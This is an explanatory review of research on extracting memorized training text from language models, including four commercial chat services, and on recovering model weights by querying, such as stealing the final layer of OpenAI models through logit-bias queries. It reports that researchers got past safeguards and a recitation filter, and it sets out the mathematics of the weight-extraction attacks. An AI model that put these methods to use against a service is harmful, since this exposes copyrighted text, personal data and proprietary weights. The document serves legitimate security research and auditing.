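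Search is another way to extract text. For each passage, the search that Cooper and colleagues use for near-verbatim matches takes about as much compute as 20 samples and returns 800 candidates. The candidates included exact copies of 10.4% of the book, including 1.8% that random sampling would not reach in 100,000 attempts. Someone without the book would still have to work out which candidate was right, and looking only at the top one gives 6.1%. The second condition therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the number of attempts, and a report should state both.

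### Do models complete text they never trained on?

In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues write that it is uncontroversial among machine-learning researchers that extracting a training text is evidence that the model memorized it. Findings in two papers from 2025 seem to contradict this. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly from the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to about 40% of them.

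The 40% figure covers only sequences that the first model had already completed, so it is not a false-positive rate for extraction. The endings were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum. Most importantly, deleting exact copies leaves inexact ones in the data. Liu and colleagues searched the data for a few randomly chosen sequences that the new model could still complete, and found a close variant of every one. When they deleted any passage that had as few as five consecutive tokens in common with a sequence, the completion rate fell to about 1%, and more of the remaining completions were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion design with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many of the texts that this model completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to circulate in slightly different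 versions.

Cooper and colleagues answer that a near-copy of a training text is itself a member, so completing it is memorization and not a counterexample. This seems right for the deletion experiment, and Liu and colleagues' own search supports it. But Liu and colleagues' criticism was narrower than the reply suggests. They objected to the common practice of deciding membership by whether two texts share a run of n tokens, and they report that completion and membership mostly coincide.

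In their second experiment, which is harder to rebut, they fine-tuned models on heavily altered copies of recent texts, including a news article and a blog post. Some of the models then produced the originals almost or entirely word for word. In one version, about half of the tokens in each copy were wrong. A 50-token passage would differ from its altered copies by roughly 25 tokens, so a rule that allows five edits would classify it as a non-member, even though the model plainly learned it from the training data. Cooper and colleagues' definition of membership has the same weakness here as the one Liu and colleagues criticize. Such data would rarely arise by accident, but under either definition, a developer could truthfully say that a text was absent from the training data even though the model recited it.

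Extracting a long, distinctive passage is therefore good evidence that the model trained on its wording in some form, but it doesn't show which copy the model trained on. If other sites have quoted a newspaper's article at length, the newspaper can't show from a completion alone that the developer took the text from the newspaper's own pages.

Morris and colleagues make a more general objection, that a suitable prompt can get a model to output almost any string. They prefer to compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge. If the model gives a text probability P and the reference gives it R, the amount memorized is

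log₂(max(P, R) ÷ R) bits

Suppose both models can compute 2¹⁰⁰, with P = 0.95 and R = 0.9 for its digits. Then log₂(P/R) is less than 0.1 bits. For a passage with P = 0.1 and R = 10⁻²¹, it is about 66 bits.

This method also uses a baseline, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Cooper and colleagues test one model on both training text and other text, while Morris and colleagues compare two models on the same text. Cooper and colleagues' complaint about near-copies does little to answer the arithmetic example, which doesn't depend on them. Their own test would handle it, though, because the model would score just as high on other sums used as controls. Morris and colleagues' method has trouble with famous text. For natural language, their reference is a larger model whose training data include all of the smaller model's. If both models have memorized "The Raven", the formula gives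 a figure near zero.

### When no good control exists

The existing Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to serve as a matched control. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a broader control, such as recent mysteries by other writers, and stating this in the claim. They also applied their highest book threshold, 10⁻²¹, to the other books as a stand-in for new prose. This can only reduce the coverage of those three books, but the threshold may still be too low for a fourth author whose writing is more formulaic than Dan Brown's.

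A loose match between the two sets of text matters less when the gap in their scores is large. If passages from a Holmes story scored 15 orders of magnitude above every recent mystery, differences in style would be a poor explanation. If they scored only slightly higher, the model might just be familiar with Doyle's style and characters from his other stories and their many imitations, and the comparison could not distinguish that familiarity from memory of the passages.

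## Extracting training text from commercial chat systems

An outsider who tests ChatGPT or Claude usually sees only finished text, without token probabilities. The training data are also secret, so a match has to serve as evidence both that the text was in the training data and that the model memorized it. A chatbot given half a sentence tends to reply to it rather than continue it, as a base model would. The service may refuse the request, or a filter may remove the text after the model has generated it. The company can change any of this at any time without telling anyone.

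### A stand-in for ChatGPT's training data

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Milad Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, tested ChatGPT without access to its secret training data. They combined four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte proxy dataset. OpenAI had probably collected many of the same web pages. They counted a long passage from ChatGPT as extracted training data if it also appeared word for word in the proxy.

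They set the minimum length at 50 tokens after looking at news articles written too late to be in one of the collections. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens and doubled that to be safe. They also excluded repetitive output, such as lists of numbers, which can match by chance at any length.

In normal use, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, seemed to reproduce almost none of its training text. Of the 50 million tokens it generated, 0.02% belonged to a matching passage, a lower rate than for any of the open models in the study. After the researchers got past its safeguards, the rate was about 150 times as high. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, that also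 appeared in the proxy.

A proxy misses any text that the company collected but the public collections lack. Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 online, but only 70 in the proxy. The search also accepted near-exact matches, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, the result casts some doubt on their estimate that doubling the size of the proxy would reveal only about 20% more matches. That estimate assumed that any added text would resemble the text already in the proxy, and the rest of the web may not.

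The choice of proxy can also distort comparisons between models. Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B are similar in size and accuracy, but Mistral had more than ten times as many different matching sequences. Part of the difference could be because the proxy was closer to Mistral's training data. Nasr and colleagues doubted that this could explain all of it. The proxy included a terabyte of Falcon's own training data, which supports their view because it should have made Falcon's matches easier to find.

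### From ten thousand passages to a gigabyte

The more often a tester sees the same passages, the closer they are to having found all the text that can be extracted. The Good-Turing method, a standard estimate, uses the share of matches seen exactly once as the chance that the next match will be new. If 900 of 1,000 matches are strings that have appeared only once, about 90% of the next matches should be new. In the ChatGPT experiment, over 93% of the different strings had appeared only once, so the testers had extracted only a small part of the available text for their $200.

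Continuing this calculation gave a lower bound of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10,000 passages because the sequences overlap, so a single 1,000-token passage contains 951 of them.

Nasr and colleagues advised against relying on this method. It needed about 500 million examples to give a stable estimate for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, over a thousand times as many as they had from ChatGPT. They instead assumed that new training sequences would become rarer at roughly the same rate for ChatGPT as for GPT-Neo, which gave an estimate of hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.

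The gigabyte figure is therefore a projection from a different model. Only several hundred of the passages recovered from ChatGPT were longer than 1,000 characters, so the recovered text came to well under 20 megabytes. That is still plenty to show that the service leaked training data, and the projection may well be too low, as the researchers expected. But the paper's abstract lists ChatGPT among models that yield "gigabytes of training data", which gives the impression that the researchers had extracted that much from it.

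The team published a later version at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, adding experiments in which an altered ChatGPT produced pieces of *New York Times* articles. Cooper, a co-author, points out that the altered model was no longer the one most people used. Such results are good evidence about what the original training left in the weights but much weaker evidence about what an ordinary user would see.

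### Thirteen books on four services

A tester looking for a particular book doesn't need a proxy for the whole training set. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven were in copyright in the United States, and the other two were *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, so the results were likely to be high and a poor guide to the average book.

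For each book, the researchers gave the system a short opening, typically the first sentence or two, and checked whether the reply roughly matched the text that followed. If it did, they repeatedly asked the system to continue, without supplying more of the book. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two systems. A run ended when the reply was a refusal, an error or a statement that the book had ended, or when the run reached a set number of requests.

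### Scoring a book-length output

A chatbot's version of a novel may drop a sentence, change a few words and then return to the original, so requiring an exact match would be useless. Counting every shared phrase would be too generous, since any two English novels have many short phrases in common. Ahmed and colleagues use near-verbatim recall, the measure that Barmina and colleagues also used on open models, and calculate it in these steps:

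1. Find the longest run of words that is identical in the book and the output, then search the text on either side of it in the same way. This gives a list of matching blocks in the order of the book.
2. Join neighbouring blocks that are at most two words apart, then drop any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining blocks that are at most ten words apart, then drop any with fewer than 100 matching words.
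4. Add up the matching words that are left and divide by the number of words in the book.

Two blocks can be joined only if the gap between them is about as long in the output as in the book. The two lengths can differ by at most one word in step 2 and three in step 3. Words in the gaps never count towards the total.

For example, an output might contain five blocks that match text in an invented story of 1,000 words. One word separates the first two blocks. The second and third are separated by six words in the story and five in the output. The last two are far from the others and from each other.

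| After this step | Matching words in each block |
|---|---|
| Finding identical runs | 60, 30, 25, 80, 15 |
| Joining across gaps of up to 2 words | 90, 25, 80, 15 |
| Dropping blocks under 20 words | 90, 25, 80 |
| Joining across gaps of up to 10 words | 115, 80 |
| Dropping blocks under 100 words | 115 |

The score is 115 ÷ 1,000, or 11.5%, although 210 words matched. The 80-word block is excluded, although it is more than twice as long as the 37 or so words that researchers normally accept as extraction. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose strict minimums, though they thought shorter ones would also have been reasonable. The score can also omit passages that come out in the wrong order, and it counts a repeated passage only once.

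### What came out

These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other experiments gave 10% or less.

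A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 is about 3,700 words, because that book is much longer.

Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry* wrongly calls the 95.8% an "accuracy rate". The score is the share of the book that appears in the output, regardless of how much other text the output contains. Claude's output for *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5%, but it was not a clean copy of the novel, because repeated passages run through nearly twenty pages of the published comparison.

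Studies can also measure the share of a book extracted in very different ways. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which Cooper criticized for counting five-word matches, also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its coverage figures pool 100 outputs for every excerpt. Cooper calculates that a book divided into 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 outputs, with about 100 times as much text as the book itself. A single matching phrase also counts at every place the book uses it. With that much text to search, common phrases alone could cover a good part of a novel. Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, generally score a single run and ignore any match below 100 words.

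### One control book

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the systems got past the opening check, as expected for an unseen book, but one control can't establish an error rate. The formula used for the Wikipedia passages gives a p-value of at least 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, with a single control. The control also never reached the scoring stage, so it couldn't show whether the scoring gives false alarms.

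The main evidence for memorization is the length of the matches. In the new novels that Cooper and colleagues used as controls, even the most predictable 50-token passages, apart from quotations, were extremely unlikely to be reproduced word for word. When a model produces a block of several thousand matching words from a prompt of a sentence or two, the only plausible explanation is that it trained on that text. This doesn't show that the company trained on the whole book. Ahmed and colleagues make that claim only for the four books that Claude reproduced almost completely. For the others, they claim only that the model trained on the passages it reproduced.

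### Why the scores do not rank the systems

Ahmed and colleagues say the *Harry Potter* table should not be read as a safety ranking, and I think they are right.

Each figure comes from one run, generally the best the researchers obtained with the settings they had chosen for that system. The settings differed in reply length, the number of requests allowed and the penalties for repeating words. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers tried nine combinations of penalties on the first *Harry Potter* novel and used the highest-scoring one for every other book. The 76.8% is therefore the highest score from that search, but some of the other books did better with a different combination.

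The runs also ended for different reasons. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and server errors ended some of Grok 3's runs. Cost isn't a good guide to how well a system resists extraction either. The Decoder points out that GPT-4.1 was cheap because it refused early, and Claude was expensive because Anthropic charged for processing long contexts.

A fair comparison would need the same books, the same number of attempts and an equal effort to find good settings for each system, with several runs of each. It would also have to treat the bypassing of safeguards the same way for every system. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 might have given different results if the researchers had bypassed their safeguards too. Reports should at least separate results obtained with a bypass from those obtained without one, because Lemley and Cooper expect the ease of extraction to matter in court.

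### What a failed attempt shows

Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, published in 2012, is in the pirated collection Books3, but it failed the opening check on all four systems, as did the control. Testing from the outside may therefore not distinguish a book the model was never trained on from one it was trained on but didn't reproduce.

Nasr and colleagues tested how often ChatGPT fails to reproduce text it has memorized. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from it and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly and another 4% with small differences. A related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75% when given the same openings. An auditor who used ordinary prompts on ChatGPT would have missed more than 90% of this memorized text.

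GPT-4.1's result for *Harry Potter* has the same weakness. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted at each chapter, supplied its first sentence and kept trying after refusals, they recovered more text from several books. They also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, which they couldn't do reliably through the API. This trial was informal, but it means that a result from one interface to a service may not hold for another.

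Repeating a failed request also adds less evidence when the attempts are not independent. Ahmed and colleagues set the randomness of all four systems to zero, so that each would normally choose its most probable token. Under that setting, a thousand repetitions provide closer to the evidence of one attempt than that of a thousand independent attempts.

Studies should count refusals and wrong continuations separately instead of reporting both as "not extracted". When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote its own version of the opening scene, with the right characters and events but different wording, and scored zero. This is weak evidence that the text was not easily available. A refusal is no evidence about the weights, since the system may refuse because of the request alone.

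### What a filter does to the measurement

Filters can also make extraction fail. In early runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to Google's documentation on the recitation of copyrighted material. Ahmed and colleagues found a way around this, so they measured Gemini's score with the filter at least partly bypassed. The same weights would have scored lower with the filter fully working.

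The score's minimum block length can make this effect larger. If a model has memorized an entire novel, but a filter cuts off every reply once 60 words in a row match the book, and each request starts in a different part of the book, a score that ignores blocks under 100 words will be zero. A provider could truthfully report that score, but it would reflect the filter rather than how much the model has memorized.

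An empty reply like this may itself be a sign of memorization, because the filter presumably acted on text that the model had begun to produce. But the tester can't see that text, so they can't tell whether it was a memorized chapter or a famous quotation. The *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* researchers ran into the same filter. *Once more, with feeling*, an article from the London Freelance Branch of a journalists' union, quotes their argument that the filter implies Google keeps internal copies of the works. Google must have something to compare the output with, but it could be an index or a set of digital fingerprints, and neither would show what is in the weights.

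Only the provider can easily separate the two questions, by running the same test with the filter on and off. Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about chat training. They thought the base model behind ChatGPT might not have been hard to audit, but OpenAI had not made it public.

### Telling the companies first

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and wait, often 90 days, before publishing. Both teams did this. Nasr and colleagues discovered the weakness in ChatGPT on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and published in November. They thank OpenAI for working with them to reduce the problem. Others had noticed the same behaviour in early August and discussed it publicly without realizing that the output was training data.

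Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and report that the first three acknowledged the notice. On November 29, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available on Claude's chat page. Companies routinely retire old models, so this may not have been a response to the notice. When the 90-day period ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

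The custom of giving companies 90 days before disclosure suits software flaws better than memorization. In that time, a company can block one extraction method by adding a filter or refusing certain requests, but the memorized text stays in the weights until the company changes or replaces the model. A later test that extracts nothing may show only that the known method no longer works.

The delay also makes findings harder to check, because the service may have changed by the time of publication. Ahmed and colleagues tested dated versions of Claude and GPT-4.1, so others can repeat those tests for as long as the companies offer these versions. For Gemini and Grok, they give only general model names, which a company can reassign to a newer version. They published full comparisons for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, so outsiders can recalculate the scores for those two books. They did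 not do so for the books in copyright, including *Harry Potter*, so outsiders have to trust the reported scores.

According to Futurism's article on the study, Google told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model, and OpenAI told it that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Both statements predate the experiments by two years. They may be defensible if a copy means a readable file inside the model, but they are hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing out three-quarters of a novel from its opening lines.

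### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the book experiment on a model released in 2026. The nearest follow-ups used older systems. Researchers used a Carnegie Mellon method called RECAP to reconstruct copyrighted text from Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, according to The Decoder. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* covers GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1.

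According to that paper, the three models tested memorized the same parts of the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90. If so, results for one company's model would predict results for another's fairly well. But every model received prompts based on the same plot summaries, so passages with revealing summaries or predictable wording would score highly on all three, whether or not the models had memorized them.

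We also can't predict from the trend in open models how newer commercial ones will behave, because that trend differs between Meta's models and Google's. Nor can we tell from the 2025 figures whether the systems that have replaced the ones Ahmed and colleagues tested would reveal more training text or less.

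## Recovering weights by querying a model

Parameter recovery calculates a model's weights from its answers. Researchers have used it to obtain working equivalents of some small networks, but from commercial language models, they have recovered only a single layer.

### Four standards for a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish four goals, from the easiest to the hardest:

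- Task accuracy: the copy is right as often as the original.
- Fidelity: the copy gives the same answers as the original on a stated set of inputs, including the wrong answers.
- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input.
- Exact extraction: the copy has the same design and the same weights.

Suppose somebody claims to have copied a company's spam filter, and the two filters give these results on ten emails:

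| Emails | Correct label | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Spam | Not spam | Spam |
| 5–8 | Not spam | Not spam | Spam |
| 9–10 | Spam | Spam | Spam |

Each filter is right about six emails, so they are equally accurate. But they agree on only two, so the fidelity is 20%. This "copy" labels everything as spam and was made without using the original, so equal accuracy alone is no evidence of extraction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a copy can be more accurate than the original and still match it poorly.

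Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues twice trained a model to sort pictures of clothing, using the same data but different random choices. The two versions agreed on 93.4% of the test pictures but only 60.2% of pictures made of random pixels. Repeating the random choices exactly raised these figures only to 93.7% and 65.7%, because the processors introduce tiny variations. Training a copy on the original's answers is therefore a poor way to reach functional equivalence, and the exact methods calculate the weights instead.

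Nobody can recover the exact weights of most networks by querying them, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If such a neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, it multiplies a positive signal by 12. Weights of 6 and 2 do the same, so nobody can tell from the outputs which pair the network uses. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output either, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders.

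An extracted model can be functionally equivalent to the original, meaning that the two agree on every input, but this is hard to verify. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks always agree is in general as hard as some of the hardest known search problems, even when both sets of weights are known. Researchers therefore report a measured error or rate of agreement.

### Solving for the weights

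Tramèr and colleagues started with logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total to a probability. For one input x, weight w and constant b, the conversion can be undone:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w × x + b

If the model returns a probability of 73.1% for x = 0, the left-hand side is 1, so b = 1. If it returns 95.3% for x = 1, the left-hand side is about 3, so w = 2. These two queries recover the entire model. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover it, however much data the owner used for training.

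The researchers tried this on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts in place of a victim's. Copying a model that recognizes handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. On another service, BigML, a different method copied two decision trees, one with 1,150 queries and the other with 4,013. All the copies matched their originals on every input tested.

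Querying a neural network also gives equations for its weights, but they have no simple solution, so the researchers searched for weights that fitted the answers. For a network with 2,225 unknown weights, 1,112 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test data and 94.3% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. These attacks relied on the probabilities the services returned. When a service gave only the winning label, copying some kinds of model took up to 100 times as many queries.

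### Reading the weights from the bends

ReLU networks allow a more precise method. If someone changes the input steadily in one direction, the output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, and then the line bends. The change in slope equals the neuron's incoming weight in that direction times its outgoing weight. For example, a neuron with incoming weights of 3 and 6 and an outgoing weight of 2 produces slope changes of 6 and 12 along its two inputs. The second incoming weight must therefore be twice the first, and this ratio is enough because of the scaling symmetry.

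Jagielski and colleagues used this to recover networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the weights like the secret key of a cipher and extended the method to deeper networks by recovering one layer, removing its effect and moving on to the next.

Their definition of success allows for small errors. A copy g is (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to the original f if, for a random input x,

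P(|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

This ε measures error in the output and is unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy. When δ = 0, it is the largest error over the range of inputs considered.

This method needed about 3 million queries to copy a network with 100,480 parameters, and the copy's largest output error was about 0.00000004. With the 2019 method, the output error for a network this size could be as large as 34. Yet in the 2019 method's original tests, on digit-recognition networks of about 100,000 parameters, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.98% of test images. A copy can therefore agree with the original on ordinary images and still have large errors on other inputs.

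The deeper networks in the 2020 paper were tiny, with at most about 4,000 parameters. A bend reveals a neuron's weights except for whether all their signs should be flipped, so in general the attack had to try every combination of neuron signs in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues removed this obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). They change the input in a way that strongly affects one neuron and check whether the output changes. If the neuron is off, it blocks the change, and repeating this test at many points reveals the neuron's sign. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, they found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment recovered only the signs, but earlier methods can supply the rest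 of each neuron's weights.

At 64 bits per weight, this network's weights take up about 77 million bits. The 2,048 signs are less than 0.003% of that, but the attack was infeasible without them. The number of recovered bits is therefore a poor measure of how close an attacker is to a working copy.

### How far the exact methods reach

The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's design, can submit any input and sees the full output, calculated with 64-bit numbers. Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovers equivalent networks from labels alone, taking several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers a close relative of the ReLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known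 Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address networks whose design the attacker doesn't know.

The 1.2 million figure dates from 2023, and later attacks may have handled larger networks. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which studies extraction through a chip's power use, still describes the targets of efficient query attacks as relatively small or simple. It adds that these attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and don't apply to the larger image models it studies, which use 16-bit numbers. A language model with 7 billion parameters is nearly 6,000 times the size of the 2023 network.

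Besides their size, language models have other features that hinder these attacks. Their inputs are discrete tokens, so an attacker can't make the tiny changes needed to find a bend in the model's output. They also have components that these attacks can't handle, and their interfaces return rounded outputs.

### The last layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) got around these problems by starting from the model's last layer instead of its first. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its internal state, whose length is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this state by a large table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a fixed formula converts the scores to probabilities.

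The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the scores can't vary freely. Take an invented model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D. For an internal state (a, b), its last layer gives A the score a, B the score b, C the score 2a + b and D the score a + 3b. Three prompts might produce these scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
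| Prompt 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 15 |

The scores for prompt 3 are the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2. Any further prompt would also give a combination of those two rows, because the model has only two numbers to vary. The rank of the table is its number of independent rows. As an investigator collects more rows, the rank rises to 2 and stops, which reveals the model's width.

The same rows reveal the last layer. Its true weights are the lists (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3), which determine how much a and b contribute to each score. The investigator has (2, 1, 5, 5) and (1, 3, 5, 10) instead, but combinations of these two lists produce the same set of possible scores.

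In a real model, rounding makes every row look slightly independent, so the researchers looked for the point where additional dimensions suddenly contribute almost nothing. Their estimate was exact or off by one for five of six open models with known widths. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768. The researchers found that GPT-2 Small uses only 757 dimensions, so the method measures the width a model uses, which may be less than its designed width.

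### Results from OpenAI's models

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. With this option, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list of scores over many queries. OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
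|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers write in one sentence that the attack on the whole layer worked for all five models, but in the notes to their results table they write that they did not run it on the last three, to protect the weights. The evidence for full recovery of the layer therefore comes from ada and babbage.

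To check the results for ada and babbage, the researchers found the combination of the recovered lists that best fitted the real weights and measured the remaining difference. The typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, random weights had an error of about 0.02. The fitting step couldn't produce such a close match by itself, because it adjusts far fewer numbers than the layer has weights.

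This is unusually strong evidence for a test on a commercial model, since the owner checked the answer. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently but had no such confirmation. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. They found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650 but estimated the width at 4,096, reasoning that widths are traditionally powers of two and that corrupted answers would push the measurement up.

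That correction is questionable, because OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two, and a width of 4,608 would fit the raw measurement without any corrupted answers. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. This guess depends on the corrected width, which is itself a guess, and they acknowledge that the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The raw measurement is good evidence that the width was at most about 4,650, but the width of 4,096 and the parameter count are much less certain.

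### After the interfaces changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped users' score adjustments from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. In simulations, the researchers could still recover the scores from the chosen tokens alone, but they needed about 3.7 queries per score, up from 0.25.

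Removing the adjustment option would have blocked every method known to Finlayson and colleagues. But developers have legitimate uses for it, such as blocking unwanted words, and Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings might leak the same information. Finlayson and colleagues argued against new restrictions, partly because customers can use the same measurements to detect unannounced changes to a provider's model.

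A provider could also fake the measured width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding dimensions filled with random noise too weak to noticeably affect its answers. An outsider's measurement is therefore reliable only if the provider has not done this or confirms the figure.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers don't combine their inputs as simply. Eight months later, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) still described the last layer as one of several isolated components that researchers had stolen. That paper is a theoretical study of whether queries could efficiently recover whole models of a simpler kind, such as the hidden Markov models used in early language processing.

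Output scores can also leak other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the top 20 scores are enough to predict, better than chance, attributes that the query didn't ask about. This leak is a privacy problem, but it doesn't reveal any weights.

### What 5.9% of a model is worth

Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Its last layer contains 4,096 × 100,000 = 409.6 million weights, or about 5.9% of the total. An attacker who recovered that layer would have extracted about 5.9% of the model's parameters, but this figure is misleading in several ways.

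First of all, the attacker doesn't have the actual weights. As in the four-token example, the recovered layer is correct only up to a change of coordinates:

recovered layer = true layer × G

G is an unknown table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The model's answers would stay exactly the same if its earlier layers changed to compensate for G. In ordinary language models, this compensation works only for some choices of G, which in principle leaves about half as many numbers unknown, but Carlini and colleagues have no efficient way to narrow down the choices at this scale.

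The number of weight bits recovered is therefore not well defined from outside, so a single-bit threshold for weights would have no clear meaning in a test that only queries the model. In the four-token example, none of the eight recovered numbers equals the true weight in the same position, yet the recovered layer allows exactly the same scores, so a count of matching bits would make the recovery look like a failure. The owner can check the result by lining up the recovered layer with the true one, as OpenAI's confirmation made possible, but an outsider can't tell which bits of the stored file they have.

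Models stored in a compressed form, with only 4 or 8 bits per weight, may be an exception. Most choices of G would turn the weights into numbers that this format can't represent, so an attacker could in principle use the format to identify the true layer. Carlini and colleagues note that searching for it is extremely hard in general, though particular cases might be easier.

The percentage also depends on the size of the vocabulary. If the same 7-billion-parameter model had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its last layer would make up only 1.9% of the parameters. For Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192 and the same vocabulary size, the figure is about 0.4%. The attack is equally successful in all three cases.

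The last layer holds 5.9% of the parameters but can't answer a question or complete a sentence on its own, so the share of parameters recovered overstates the capability recovered. The layer only converts an internal state into scores, and the other 94.1% of the parameters produce that state. In the example, the attacker knows that C's score is always twice A's plus B's, but not which scores a new prompt will produce.

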